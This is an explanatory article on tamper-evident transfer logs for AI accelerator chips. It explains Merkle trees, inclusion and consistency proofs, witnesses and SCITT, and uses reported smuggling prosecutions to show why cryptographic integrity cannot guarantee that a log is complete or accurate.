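# Integrity and completeness in logs of AI chip transfers

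## The journey of an AI chip and what a transfer log is for

A transfer log for AI chips records who has had each chip and where they kept it. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training or running AI models. One example is the H100 from the American company Nvidia, which usually reaches its buyer inside a server with several others. A transfer is any change in a chip's holder or location, including exports, resales, and a company moving its own servers between buildings. Researchers have proposed such logs since at least 2023, mainly to help governments notice diversion, which means moving a chip to a user or country that its export rules or licence do not allow.

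Computer scientists have good methods for making a list that nobody can change unnoticed. Those methods protect what people wrote down, but they don't help if a smuggler never reports a sale or gives a false address from the start, as smugglers will want to do.

### From the foundry to the data centre

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them, so an accelerator passes through several firms before its first sale. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, worked out the likely order of the steps from Nvidia's regulatory filings, and Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) has a newer list of suppliers. Together they give roughly this route for one accelerator:

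1. A foundry such as Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes many copies of the processor on a silicon wafer. A log can count wafers at this point, but there is no separate chip to list yet.
2. A packaging firm cuts up the wafer, tests the pieces and joins the good ones to memory, which Nvidia buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. If the foundry hands the wafer to another company for this work, that is the first change of custody. The log also needs an entry for each piece that goes to scrap, because otherwise "scrapped" is an easy explanation for a missing chip.
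3. The packaged chip goes to Nvidia for quality checks. Grunewald and Aird were unsure whether this happens in Taiwan, the United States or elsewhere.
4. A contract manufacturer such as Hon Hai (also known as Foxconn), Wistron or Fabrinet assembles the chip into a finished board or module.
5. The board goes, perhaps by way of a regional warehouse, to a server maker, which builds it into a machine under its own brand. The standard H100 design takes four or eight chips. From here on, one delivery moves many chips at once.
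6. The server maker sells the machine to a distributor, or straight to the buyer.
7. The buyer installs it in a data centre. Later the buyer may move it, resell it, send it away for repair or scrap it, and a log would need an entry each time.

Some routes have an extra stop. In February 2026 the US government licensed Nvidia to ship small numbers of its H200 chips to specific customers in China, on condition that the chips first be inspected in the United States.

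The early steps are the easiest to watch. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying rules on AI training, counted fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide able to make chips at the 14-nanometre level or below. Packaging plants are more spread out, so Shavit wanted a chain of custody to begin at the wafer, with whoever last held any missing wafers or cut pieces responsible for them. Grunewald and Aird doubted that anyone diverts chips in large numbers before they are sold. They reasoned that Nvidia has to track its parts closely to keep production running, and that a chip that hasn't been tested or packaged is less useful to a thief. They inferred this from how such companies normally work, and nobody had audited it.

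Chip companies know less about where their chips are after the sale. In its annual filing, Nvidia lists server makers, system integrators and distributors among its direct customers, so its sales records may stop one or two firms before the data centre. How much more it learns depends on how the buyer orders. According to Grunewald and Aird, an order placed with a server maker also involves talks with Nvidia, which decides who gets chips and when, while a purchase from a distributor involves little or no contact with Nvidia. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) concludes that American chip firms often do not know where their chips end up.

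### Why exports are restricted, and why third countries matter

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It wants to curb China's AI and military capabilities, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026), and Shavit notes that the Commerce Department also cited the risk of human rights abuses. Chinese developers still want the chips. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, Grunewald and Fist found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. A buyer who cannot order from Nvidia directly can turn to a company in a country where the sale is lawful. Grunewald described the usual pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*: a shell company or distributor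 in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes an alleged scheme of this kind. In October 2026, American prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of a computer supplier, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. They say that the purchases relied on false end-user documents and that the servers travelled through Malaysia and Singapore. One shipment of 27 servers allegedly went to Kuala Lumpur before being transferred to a buyer based in China. No court has ruled on the charges. The total volume of smuggling is uncertain, though Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains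 that in November 2026 the United States extended its licence requirements to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, citing diversion risks.

Goods sent through a third country are either re-exported or transshipped, and the two routes leave different paperwork. Re-exported goods clear customs in the third country before leaving again, so there should be an import record. Transshipped goods wait in a customs area and never formally enter the country. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers with advanced AI chips from the free trade zone at the country's main airport. The servers were on their way from one Asian country to another and had been declared as electric components.

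A customer in China can also use a chip without any transfer, by renting computing power over the internet from a data centre in Southeast Asia. A log of physical transfers would not record this, because the hardware doesn't move. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), which administers US export controls, the American rule of November 2026 covers this practice too.

### A minimal log entry

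A useful entry can be short. The values below are invented.

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | Serial number ending 0417 | Ties the entry to one physical chip |
| Sender | Server maker A | Should match the current holder of record |
| Receiver | Distributor B | Becomes the new holder of record |
| Time | 14 March 2026, 09:30 UTC | Puts the chip's entries in order |
| Declared place | A warehouse in Penang, Malaysia | Where B claims to keep the chip |
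| Signatures | A's and B's | Tie both parties to the same text |

The holder of record is the party that the log lists as having the chip now. Both the sender and the receiver sign each entry. If only the sender signed, it could name any receiver, including a company that had never heard of the deal. With both signatures required, the sender can't lie about who received the chip without the named receiver's help. The declared place is the weakest field because it is only a claim by the receiver, who wants the chip.

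Proposals differ on who would write the entries. Grunewald and Aird wanted exporters to report to BIS, which would keep the reports in a central database or even a spreadsheet. Grunewald and Fist would extend the reporting to re-exports and changes of ownership, so that a sale between two foreign companies would also produce an entry. Shavit, writing about treaties between rival states, proposed a directory of chip owners that all of them could trust, with an international consortium of governments overseeing the supply chain.

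Deciding who can see the log is difficult because a record of every transfer also lists every seller's customers. BIS would need to see the whole log to look for suspicious patterns. The governments of the countries where the chips arrive also have an interest in seeing it, and today they may know less than the seller does. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia in November 2026 to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its customer checks.

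### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The widely used function SHA-256 takes an input of any length and returns a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one digit of a serial number gives a hash that looks completely different. Some inputs must share a hash, since there are more possible inputs than hashes, but finding such a pair by trial would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far beyond any computer. A regulator who keeps the hash of a log entry in March can recompute it from the entry in June, and if the two hashes match, the entry has not changed.

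A digital signature ties an entry to a key. Distributor B creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it hands out. To sign an entry, B's software computes the hash of the entry and combines it with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key produced the signature, and that the text has not changed since. Somebody still has to vouch that the public key belongs to Distributor B, and a shell company can obtain a key as easily as any other. A valid signature also doesn't show that the entry is true, since B can sign a false address.

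If each entry in a log is signed separately, the operator can delete one and the signatures on the others will still be valid. The operator should therefore also hash the whole list and give the hash to outsiders. Anyone who keeps that hash can detect a later deletion, because deleting an entry changes the hash of the list.

### Integrity, completeness and accuracy

People who call a transfer log "reliable" can easily confuse three properties. Integrity means that nobody can change or remove an entry in the log without detection. Completeness means that every transfer has an entry. Accuracy means that each entry matches what happened to the physical chip.

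Suppose server maker A ships ten chips to distributor B, but the log receives only nine entries. One of the nine wrongly names distributor C as the receiver, and C signed it, either carelessly or by arrangement. Nobody changes the entries after they are signed, so the log's integrity is perfect. Its completeness is nine out of ten, and eight of the nine entries are accurate. The log therefore describes eight of the ten transfers correctly, but all nine entries pass every cryptographic check.

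The errors may be discovered, but only with information from outside the log. If the factory registered the chip whose sale has no entry, A is still its holder of record, and an inspector who asks A to produce it will find it gone. If nobody registered it, nothing in the log leads to it, and the inspector needs a separate count of what the factory made. The error with the chip listed under C is easier to catch if B later resells the chip and reports the sale, which a smuggler would not do, because the sender will not match the holder of record.

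Conversely, a log can be complete and accurate but easy to alter. An office spreadsheet might record all ten transfers correctly, but anyone with the password can rewrite it.

A rack with 72 restricted Nvidia chips was recently found in a Shanghai data centre, The Rakyat Post reported. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that had assembled the rack, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer and said it had shipped the rack legally in late 2025, with the required permits and a signed agreement against diversion. If Gigabyte's account is right, its record of the delivery was accurate, and it was useful because it gave investigators a company to question. But Gigabyte's records didn't cover the chips' later journey, so it had to ask its customer what had happened next. The trace began only after the rack had been found in China.

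### The oracle problem

Writers on blockchains call the underlying difficulty the oracle problem. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and check against one another. Programs that run on it can use only data in the ledger, so an outside source, called an oracle, has to supply any other fact, such as whether a container has reached Rotterdam. The ledger stores the oracle's report securely even if the report is false.

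Cryptocurrencies mostly avoid this problem because a coin exists only as a ledger entry and moves only when the ledger changes. But people can move physical goods, such as servers, across a border without changing the ledger. Companies that put supply chains on blockchains had the same problem with tags and printed codes. A scan at the warehouse door proves that the tag was there, but the goods may have gone elsewhere, or somebody may have moved the tag to another box.

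Having more parties report a transfer helps when their interests conflict. An honest buyer has good reason to refuse to sign for ten chips when nine arrive. A seller and its own shell company share an interest, so they will both sign a false record. Customs officers are more independent, but much of what they know comes from declarations. The declaration for the servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport was false, and customs officers found the AI chips by inspecting the shipment.

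Shavit's design includes physical inspection. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the owner directory and examine the hardware, which can expose false entries. However, this sampling cannot find chips that are missing from the directory. To find those, inspectors would have to search data centres detected in some other way.

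## What a Merkle log proves about its entries

Outsiders who hold one hash of the whole log can detect later changes, but to check a single entry against that hash, they need a copy of every other entry. In a log of chip sales, those entries include competitors' customers. In a Merkle log, the operator hashes the entries, combines the hashes in pairs, and keeps combining the results until one hash is left. A reader can then check one entry with a few hashes, without reading the other entries.

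The best-known use of Merkle logs is Certificate Transparency, a system for recording the certificates that authenticate websites. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) described the first version, and *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) revised it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published both as experimental specifications. Both note that the method would work for other kinds of data.

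### Building a tree of eight transfers

Take a log with eight entries. The sixth records the delivery of the chip with the serial number ending 0417 from server maker A to distributor B. The operator builds the tree in four steps:

1. Hash each entry separately. This gives eight leaf hashes, L1 to L8.
2. Hash neighbouring leaves together. L1 and L2 give P1, L3 and L4 give P2, and so on up to P4.
3. Hash P1 and P2 together to get Q1, and P3 and P4 to get Q2.
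4. Hash Q1 and Q2 together to get the root, R.

```
                 R
            /         \
         Q1             Q2
        /   \          /   \
      P1     P2      P3     P4
     /  \   /  \    /  \   /  \
    L1  L2 L3  L4  L5  L6 L7  L8
```

The operator puts a zero byte in front of each entry before hashing it, and a byte with the value one in front of each pair of hashes. Without these markers, somebody could present the pair L5 and L6 as a single log entry, because an entry consisting of those two hashes would also hash to P3. The number of entries doesn't have to be a power of two. If a ninth transfer arrives, the operator hashes R together with L9 to get the new root.

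The operator then signs a tree head, which contains the root, the number of entries and the time. Readers keep tree heads and check everything else against them.

### Inclusion and consistency proofs

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the tree. Suppose B wants to check entry 6. B has the text of the entry and a signed tree head, and the operator sends the hashes L5, P4 and Q1. B hashes the entry to get L6, then combines L5 with L6 to get P3, P3 with P4 to get Q2, and Q1 with Q2 to get R. If the result equals the root in the tree head, entry 6 is in the log exactly as B has it.

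B can't read the other seven transfers from these hashes, but B could guess the text of entry 5 and test the guess against L5. Transfer entries are short and fairly predictable, so the operator should add a long random number to each one before hashing it.

A consistency proof shows that the operator only added entries to the end of the log between two tree heads. Suppose a regulator kept the tree head from when the log had six entries and its root was the hash of Q1 and P3. The operator now sends P3, P4 and Q1. The regulator recomputes the old root from Q1 and P3, and the new root from all three hashes. If both roots match those in the signed tree heads, the first six entries are the same in both trees.

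Both kinds of proof stay small as the log grows, because each doubling of the log adds only one level to the tree. An inclusion proof needs about log<sub>2</sub>(n) hashes for a log of n entries. With 2<sup>22</sup> entries, or roughly four million, the proof needs 22 hashes of 32 bytes each, which is 704 bytes. A consistency proof can need one more hash. If each entry were 500 bytes, a copy of the whole log would be about two gigabytes.

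### Altered, deleted and backdated entries

Suppose the operator changes entry 6 to name distributor C as the receiver. This changes L6, and therefore P3, Q2 and R. A computer can recompute these almost instantly, but the new root does not match the tree head the operator has already signed. To keep the old root, the operator would have to find a false entry with the same hash as the real one, which no computer can feasibly do. C would also have to sign the new text.

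Deleting an entry fails in a similar way. If the operator removes entry 6, entries 7 and 8 move up one place and the root changes. Adding a new entry to bring the total back to eight doesn't hide the deletion, since no consistency proof can connect the old tree head to the new one.

However, the operator can delete the text of entry 6 and keep L6. The root and the proofs for all the other entries stay the same, so readers notice only when they ask for the missing text. For this reason, Laurie and colleagues require monitors (programs that watch a log) to inspect every new entry and to treat entries that stay unavailable for a long time as misbehaviour by the log. If B kept its own copy of the text, B can still prove that the entry was there.

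An operator might also accept an entry and never put it in the tree. In Certificate Transparency, the operator answers each accepted submission with a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a fixed period called the maximum merge delay. If the operator can't supply an inclusion proof after that period, the submitter can use the timestamp as evidence against it. The operator may also serve a tree head as old as the maximum merge delay, so a bad certificate can be in use for up to twice that time before anyone can audit it. With a delay of one day, an entry in a chip log could go unaudited for up to two days, which is probably acceptable for servers that travel by air freight and then need installing.

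Backdating is harder to detect from the entry alone. Suppose that on 2 June the operator helps B by adding a transfer with an acceptance time of 14 March. Certificate Transparency doesn't require entries to be in chronological order, so a March date can follow a May one. But a regulator who saved the 31 May tree head, which covers eight entries, can see that the "March" transfer is the ninth and must have been added after that tree head. If the merge delay is one day, an entry accepted on 14 March should also be in every tree head from 16 March onwards. If it is missing from one, the operator's signatures prove that the operator either backdated the entry or broke its promise to add it within a day.

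The parties write the transfer date, so the log can't prove that the server moved on that day. It can prove that their statement existed by the time of the first tree head that includes it.

### When readers see different logs

All these checks depend on readers having the same tree heads. A dishonest operator could keep two trees and show them to different readers, which is called a split view. For example, a reseller's customer might refuse to pay until it sees the sale in the log. The operator could show the customer a tree in which entry 8 is the sale, and show BIS a tree in which entry 8 is something harmless. The customer's inclusion proof and BIS's consistency proofs would all be valid, as long as the operator extended each tree separately.

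The scheme fails if the customer and BIS compare tree heads. They would have two heads for eight entries, with different roots and the same operator's signature on both. Laurie and colleagues wrote in 2013 that two such heads are "cryptographic proof" of misbehaviour. If the heads are for trees of different sizes, the customer and BIS can ask the operator for a consistency proof, which it will be unable to give. *tlog checkpoint*, a specification for signed tree heads, defines inconsistency this way and forbids logs from signing inconsistent heads.

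Comparing heads has proved hard to organise. The 2013 specification called its logs "untrusted" and said that everyone who used them should exchange tree heads, a practice known as gossip, with the details to follow in a separate document. In the 2021 revision, Laurie and colleagues still described gossip as an active area of research and told readers to treat each log as a trusted third party for the time being.

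A second tree would be harder to notice in a chip log than in a certificate log, because fewer people would see the entries. Certificate logs are public, so anyone can download one and compare it with other people's copies. A chip log contains confidential sales, and perhaps only BIS would read all of it.

One solution is to use independent witnesses, which are organisations that follow the log's tree heads and sign each one that is consistent with the last. Under the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, the operator sends each witness the new tree head and a proof that it is consistent with the head the witness last signed. The witness checks the operator's signature and the proof. If the new tree is the same size as the old one, the roots must be identical. After these checks, the witness saves the new head and returns its own timestamped signature, called a cosignature. It needs to store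 only the latest head for each log. It receives hashes rather than sales records, so a customs agency or a university could be a witness without learning who Nvidia's customers are.

According to *tlog cosignature*, a witness's cosignature on a root means that, at the stated time, the root belonged to the largest consistent tree the witness had seen for the log. One cosignature can't rule out a split view, since the operator may have shown a different tree to someone else. Readers should therefore require a quorum, meaning a minimum number of cosignatures from an agreed list of witnesses.

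If there are w witnesses and readers require a quorum of q cosignatures, two conflicting heads need 2q cosignatures between them, so at least 2q − w witnesses must have signed both. With five witnesses and a quorum of three, a split view therefore requires at least one witness to be dishonest or hacked. With a quorum of four, it requires at least three. A quorum of two does not prevent this attack, because the operator can show one tree to two honest witnesses and the other tree to two more.

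The readers also have to use the same list of witnesses. If BIS trusted only American witnesses and Malaysia only Malaysian ones, the operator could show each group of witnesses a different tree, and every witness would sign honestly.

An operator could also show a regulator an old tree head, with genuine cosignatures, from before an entry it wants to hide. The cosignatures are timestamped, so the regulator can reject a head that is more than a day old. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* recognises that an operator might give monitors a stale view, but it does not specify how monitors should get tree heads from witnesses.

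### Two meanings of completeness

The proofs described so far cover entries that a reader already knows about. BIS would often have a more open question, such as where chip 0417 has been. The operator might return two entries for the chip, each with a valid inclusion proof, and withhold a third. The two proofs would not reveal the omission. An ordinary Merkle log stores entries in order of arrival, so BIS can be sure it has every entry for the chip only by downloading the whole log and rebuilding the tree.

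With a second tree, arranged by chip identifier, the operator can give a shorter answer. Each leaf holds one identifier and a hash of the list of entries for that chip. The operator can send the list for 0417 with an inclusion proof, and BIS can check that no item is missing from it. If the leaves are in numerical order, the operator can also prove that an identifier is absent. To show that the tree has no chip 0418, it gives inclusion proofs showing that 0417 and 0420 are in adjacent leaves. This works only if the order is correct, because a dishonest operator could put 0418 elsewhere in the tree.

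A sparse Merkle tree gives every possible identifier one fixed place. For example, the operator can hash a chip's identifier and use the 256 bits of the result as directions, going left for a zero and right for a one. Nearly all of the tree's 2<sup>256</sup> places are empty, but nobody has to store the empty branches, because all empty branches of a given height have the same hash. An absence proof shows that the place where the chip would be is empty. In a tree with four million chips, only about 22 of the 256 neighbouring hashes on the path would normally belong to branches with anything in them, so the proof can omit the rest and stay short.

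The operator now has to keep two trees in agreement. It should record the identifier tree's root in the main log each time the root changes, and an auditor with access to every entry should rebuild the identifier tree to check that it matches the main log.

With all this in place, BIS can be certain that it has every log entry for chip 0417. This completeness of an answer is easy to confuse with the completeness that matters for smuggling, which is that every transfer has an entry.

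No tree can prove the second kind. Imagine two versions of events. In the first, B receives chip 0417 and keeps it in Penang. In the second, B receives it, secretly sells it to a company in Shenzhen and reports nothing. The operator receives the same entries in both versions, so it builds the same trees and signs the same tree heads, and every inclusion, consistency and absence proof is identical. A reader who has only the log therefore can't tell which version happened, however good the cryptography is.

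An absence proof shows only that the log has no entries for an identifier. The chip may never have existed, its maker may have failed to register it, or somebody may have mistyped the identifier. A factory could help narrow down the explanation by committing to a list of the chips it made. Certificate Transparency has the same limit, and browsers address it by rejecting certificates that lack a log's signed timestamp.

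### Logging a false transfer

An unreported sale leaves nothing in the log to check. A false report does leave something, and every check on it can succeed.

Suppose B sells chip 0417 to company D, which B's owner set up last month. B and D both sign an entry saying that D will keep the chip in Penang, but the server is already on its way to China. The operator checks the signatures, sees that B is the holder of record, and accepts the transfer as entry 9. The new root is the hash of R and L9.

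The inclusion proof for entry 9 is a single hash, R, and it verifies. So does the consistency proof from the tree with eight entries. The witnesses check that proof, find that the operator has only added to the log, and cosign the new head. BIS compares heads with Malaysian customs and finds no split view. It then looks up 0417 in the identifier tree and gets a complete list of entries, ending with D in Penang. Everyone has done these checks correctly, because the checks only compare pieces of data with each other and none involves the chip.

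Laurie and colleagues explain that Certificate Transparency logs don't detect bad certificates themselves but rely on interested parties to look for them. If somebody obtains a certificate for a bank's website that the bank never requested, the bank can find it in the log and complain. A chip log lacks this defence against false entries, because both parties named in the false sale want the entry to stay there.

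The operator can still reject some false entries, such as a transfer from someone who is not the holder of record, or one that makes the same chip appear to be in two places at once. Smugglers who know these rules will write false entries that are consistent with each other.

### What SCITT registration vouches for

The IETF also published a general architecture for supply-chain logs in June 2026, called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT), which generalises Certificate Transparency. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues wrote *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* mainly for software, but they say it also applies to statements about hardware.

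In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement about a product and sends it to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, a set of rules for what it will accept. It then adds the statement to the log and returns a signed receipt with an inclusion proof. This process is similar to having a document notarised.

Birkholz and colleagues promise that readers can identify who made a statement and independently audit the history of statements, and that an issuer can prove its statement is in the log. They don't promise that the statement is true, since issuers can make false statements by accident or on purpose, and registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". Issuers can also refuse to register some or all of their statements. Birkholz and colleagues advise readers not to accept a statement without a receipt from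 a service they trust. This helps if the seller needs somebody to accept the statement, but a smuggler's customer in Shenzhen may not care whether there is a receipt.

SCITT also uses the word "completeness". Statements about one product can share a subject label, and SCITT says that readers can use the label to ensure completeness by finding all the registered statements about that product. This completeness covers only registered statements, since the label can't lead to a statement that an issuer never registered.

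By default, the service doesn't need to read the statements it registers. The issuer can encrypt a statement's contents or register only a hash of them. This would suit chip companies that want to keep their sales private, but the service then couldn't compare an entry's sender with the holder of record. The architecture also allows a service to check the contents under its registration policy, and a chip log would probably need that option. Auditors could repeat the checks later because the service has to register the policy too.

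A chip log would also need an adjustment because each SCITT statement has one issuer, while a transfer needs signatures from both the sender and the receiver. The two parties could each register a statement about the same delivery, with the chip's identifier as the subject, and the log would change the holder of record only after both statements had arrived.

### Using a false entry against its signers

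A log can't stop B and D from lying, but it prevents them from changing their account later. Birkholz and colleagues present this as a main purpose of SCITT, so that people who make authoritative statements cannot "hide or shred the evidence" when it becomes inconvenient.

Suppose inspectors find chip 0417 in a data centre in Shenzhen in October. A log entry signed by D puts the chip in Penang, and the witnesses' cosignatures show that the entry existed by June. If D claims that it reported a later sale and the operator lost the report, investigators can ask for the signed timestamp that D should have received. The identifier tree shows that the log has no later transfer of the chip. If D adds one now with a June date, the saved tree heads will expose it.

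D could also claim that thieves took the server, or that somebody stole its private key and signed in its name. Investigators can look into both claims, for instance by asking when D reported the theft. They also need to know who registered the key and what identity checks that person went through. The signatures also give B and D some protection against false accusations, because neither the operator nor a regulator can forge a signed transfer from them as long as they keep their keys safe.

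The evidence is more useful if the rules define in advance what a signer is responsible for. In Certificate Transparency, an authority can submit a preliminary version of a certificate before issuing the real one. Laurie and colleagues treat the signature on the preliminary version as binding, so wrongly issuing it counts as wrongly issuing the real certificate, even if the real one never follows. The log must also keep the full chain of certificates leading back to the responsible authority, so that the authority can't avoid blame by submitting only part of it. A chip log could similarly make a receiver who signs for a chip responsible for its declared location until the log records a new holder.

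SCITT leaves liability to each application, so a penalty would have to come from export law or a contract. D may no longer exist by October, as often happens with shell companies, but B also signed the same entry and may still have a business to lose.

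## How diverted chips can leave a valid record

The false sale from B to D is invented, but prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have described real schemes in which AI chips allegedly went to China while the paperwork placed them elsewhere. Nobody kept a Merkle log of those chips, but it is still useful to ask what one would have contained and whether anything in it would have looked wrong.

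Suppose an honest operator had been running a log since 2023, with two signatures on every transfer and independent witnesses cosigning the tree heads, and that people entered exactly what they told manufacturers, customs officers and inspectors at the time. This assumption slightly understates the log's deterrent effect, since someone willing to forge a document for a salesperson may hesitate to sign a permanent record. But with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, many would probably sign anyway.

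In addition to the minimal entry, each transfer in this log must name an end user, the organisation that will run the chip, because sellers and licensing officers ask about it. Inspectors must also sign their own entries listing the serial numbers they saw, the place and the date.

### Four failures

An intact log can be wrong about a chip in four ways:

1. Nobody enters a transfer, as when B secretly sold chip 0417 to a company in Shenzhen. The log is incomplete.
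2. An entry names a false end user. B buys the chip and signs a statement that it will run the chip in Penang, although it has already found a buyer in China. The sale does have an entry, but the entry is inaccurate from the day B signs it.
3. Somebody replaces the chip with a substitute. The delivery entry is true, and the chip really did arrive in Penang. B then ships it away and leaves behind something that looks like it, with the same serial number on the outside. An inspector who believes the label signs a new entry, which is inaccurate.
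4. A true entry goes out of date. An inspector sees the chip running in Penang in May, and B moves it in July without telling anyone. Every entry is accurate about the day it describes, but a reader who relies on the May entry in October will look in the wrong country. The missing July entry makes this a failure of completeness.

The four cases overlap, because the log always lacks an entry for a chip's secret journey out of Penang. They differ in what an investigator can check. After an unreported sale, the investigator can ask the holder of record to produce the chip. If the end user was false, there is a signed statement that the investigator can disprove. A new inspection is enough to reveal an outdated entry, but if inspectors come once a year and a chip leaves on a random day, the log will be wrong for six months on average before the next visit.

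Substituting another chip for the diverted one is worse than the other methods in one respect, because a recent entry from an honest inspector gives everyone a reason to stop looking.

### Relabelled chips in the December 2025 case

In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a case involving Nvidia chips allegedly exported under another brand. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. According to court documents, Hsu and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors also charged two men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, but the claims against them are allegations that Hsu's plea doesn't prove.

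The scheme began with what looked like a normal purchase. The Wire China found in the court documents that a company called Fortune Global wired $1.5 million to Hao Global on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid the same amount to the computer maker Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 300 boards with a total of 2,400 chips. Hsu and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, with 32 boards in the first shipment.

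If that first shipment went ahead as agreed, the imaginary log would have recorded a transfer of 256 chips to Hao Global, signed by both Lenovo and Hao Global. The sender, receiver and serial numbers would all have been correct, and a sale inside the United States does not need a licence for export to China.

The log would have contained no record of the next step. Prosecutors allege that the network used several American warehouses to replace the Nvidia labels with labels for "Sandkyan", a nonexistent brand, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Detains Two Men Accused of Smuggling Nvidia AI Gear to China* (2025). The law firm Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) adds that, according to the charging documents, the export papers gave a false destination and classified the goods as generic computer parts. Nobody reports such parts to a log of AI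 chips, so a customs officer would have had no reason to look the shipment up, and a search for Sandkyan would have returned nothing.

This is a failure of completeness. Months later, the log would still have listed the chips as held by Hao Global in Texas, and every proof of that entry would have been valid. An inspector could at least have used the entry to identify which company to visit. But a visit might not have established where the chips were, because prosecutors also accuse Yuan of helping to organise sham inspections.

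The payments might have raised questions earlier. A buyer that receives a deposit from one company and passes it to Lenovo two days later may well be acting for somebody else. Honest resellers also pay suppliers with their customers' deposits, so this pattern proves little by itself, but it is a good reason to ask who Fortune Global was and what it wanted with the chips. A log of chips doesn't contain bank transfers, so the regulator would have to get them another way. The other obvious check was to open a box before it left the country and look at the hardware.

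### The Taiwanese order for 130 servers

In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors allege that the buyer lied about the end user before the sale. On 24 August 2026, the prosecutors' office in Keelung indicted nine people, including an employee of Nvidia's Taiwan office and two from the Taiwan office of Super Micro, an American server maker. News reports differ on whether there were eight defendants or nine. Lee and Blanchard explain in *Nine indicted over AI server exports* that eight face charges of forgery and breach of trust over the exports, while the ninth is charged in a related case about money allegedly taken from a distributor.

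Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese company, ordered 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. Prosecutors say it falsely claimed in end-user documents that the servers would run in a rented data centre in Taiwan. Seventy-four of them went to customers in China. According to PBS NewsHour's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026), 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong. Customs officers stopped the other 56 before they left Taiwan.

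Stan (2026) points out in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* that prosecutors allege only that documents gave the wrong destination, not that anyone hacked a system or counterfeited hardware. An intact log would have listed 130 servers as held by Flying Tiger for use in Taiwan, with valid signatures from the buyer and the seller. That log would have been inaccurate from the day of the sale and incomplete once the servers left.

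To prevent diversion, Nvidia and Super Micro required buyers to be on an Nvidia whitelist, document the end user and promise not to resell, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). For orders of more than eight servers, staff from both companies also had to visit the site. Prosecutors say the defendants knew the data centre lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers and hid this. A distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office allegedly asked the company to approve the order, saying the required checks were complete.

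In the imaginary log, his assurance would have become an inspection entry with a genuine Nvidia signature. A reader would have had good reason to trust it, since signing was his job. A second signature from Super Micro might have added little because, according to GZERO Media, both companies often leave these checks to local salespeople, who have an incentive to sell.

A site's power capacity is harder to fake than a signature. If each server needs 14 kilowatts and the site has 500 kilowatts to spare, it can run only 35 of the 130 servers, whatever the documents say. (These numbers are invented because the prosecutors' figures for the site are not public.) The regulator should get the capacity figure from the power company instead of the landlord, because a project manager at the data-centre company is among the defendants.

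Flying Tiger bought the servers in three transactions, of two, 64 and 64. Before releasing the last 64, the seller could also have asked to see the first 66 running. If prosecutors are right, those servers had gone to China.

The log might also have helped customs. The exporters had declared the 56 servers for Japan, while the log would have listed them as staying in Taiwan. Lee and Blanchard report that officers "detected irregularities", and a serial-number search would have revealed a clear one. This comparison works only when the exporter truthfully declares the contents, so it would have failed for chips declared as generic parts from Sandkyan.

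### Dummy servers in the Super Micro case

An American case that prosecutors announced in March 2026 involves much larger sums. The fullest public account is *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. It summarises an indictment, so what follows is an allegation unless stated otherwise.

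The three defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of an American server manufacturer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but Super Micro, which is not a defendant, responded at once. It put Liaw and Chang on leave, ended Sun's contract, and said that their alleged conduct broke its policies, according to *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026).

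Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. The servers, often assembled in the United States, went to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they went on to China without a licence. To get the orders past Super Micro's controls, the defendants and Company-1's executives prepared false records that presented Company-1 as the end user.

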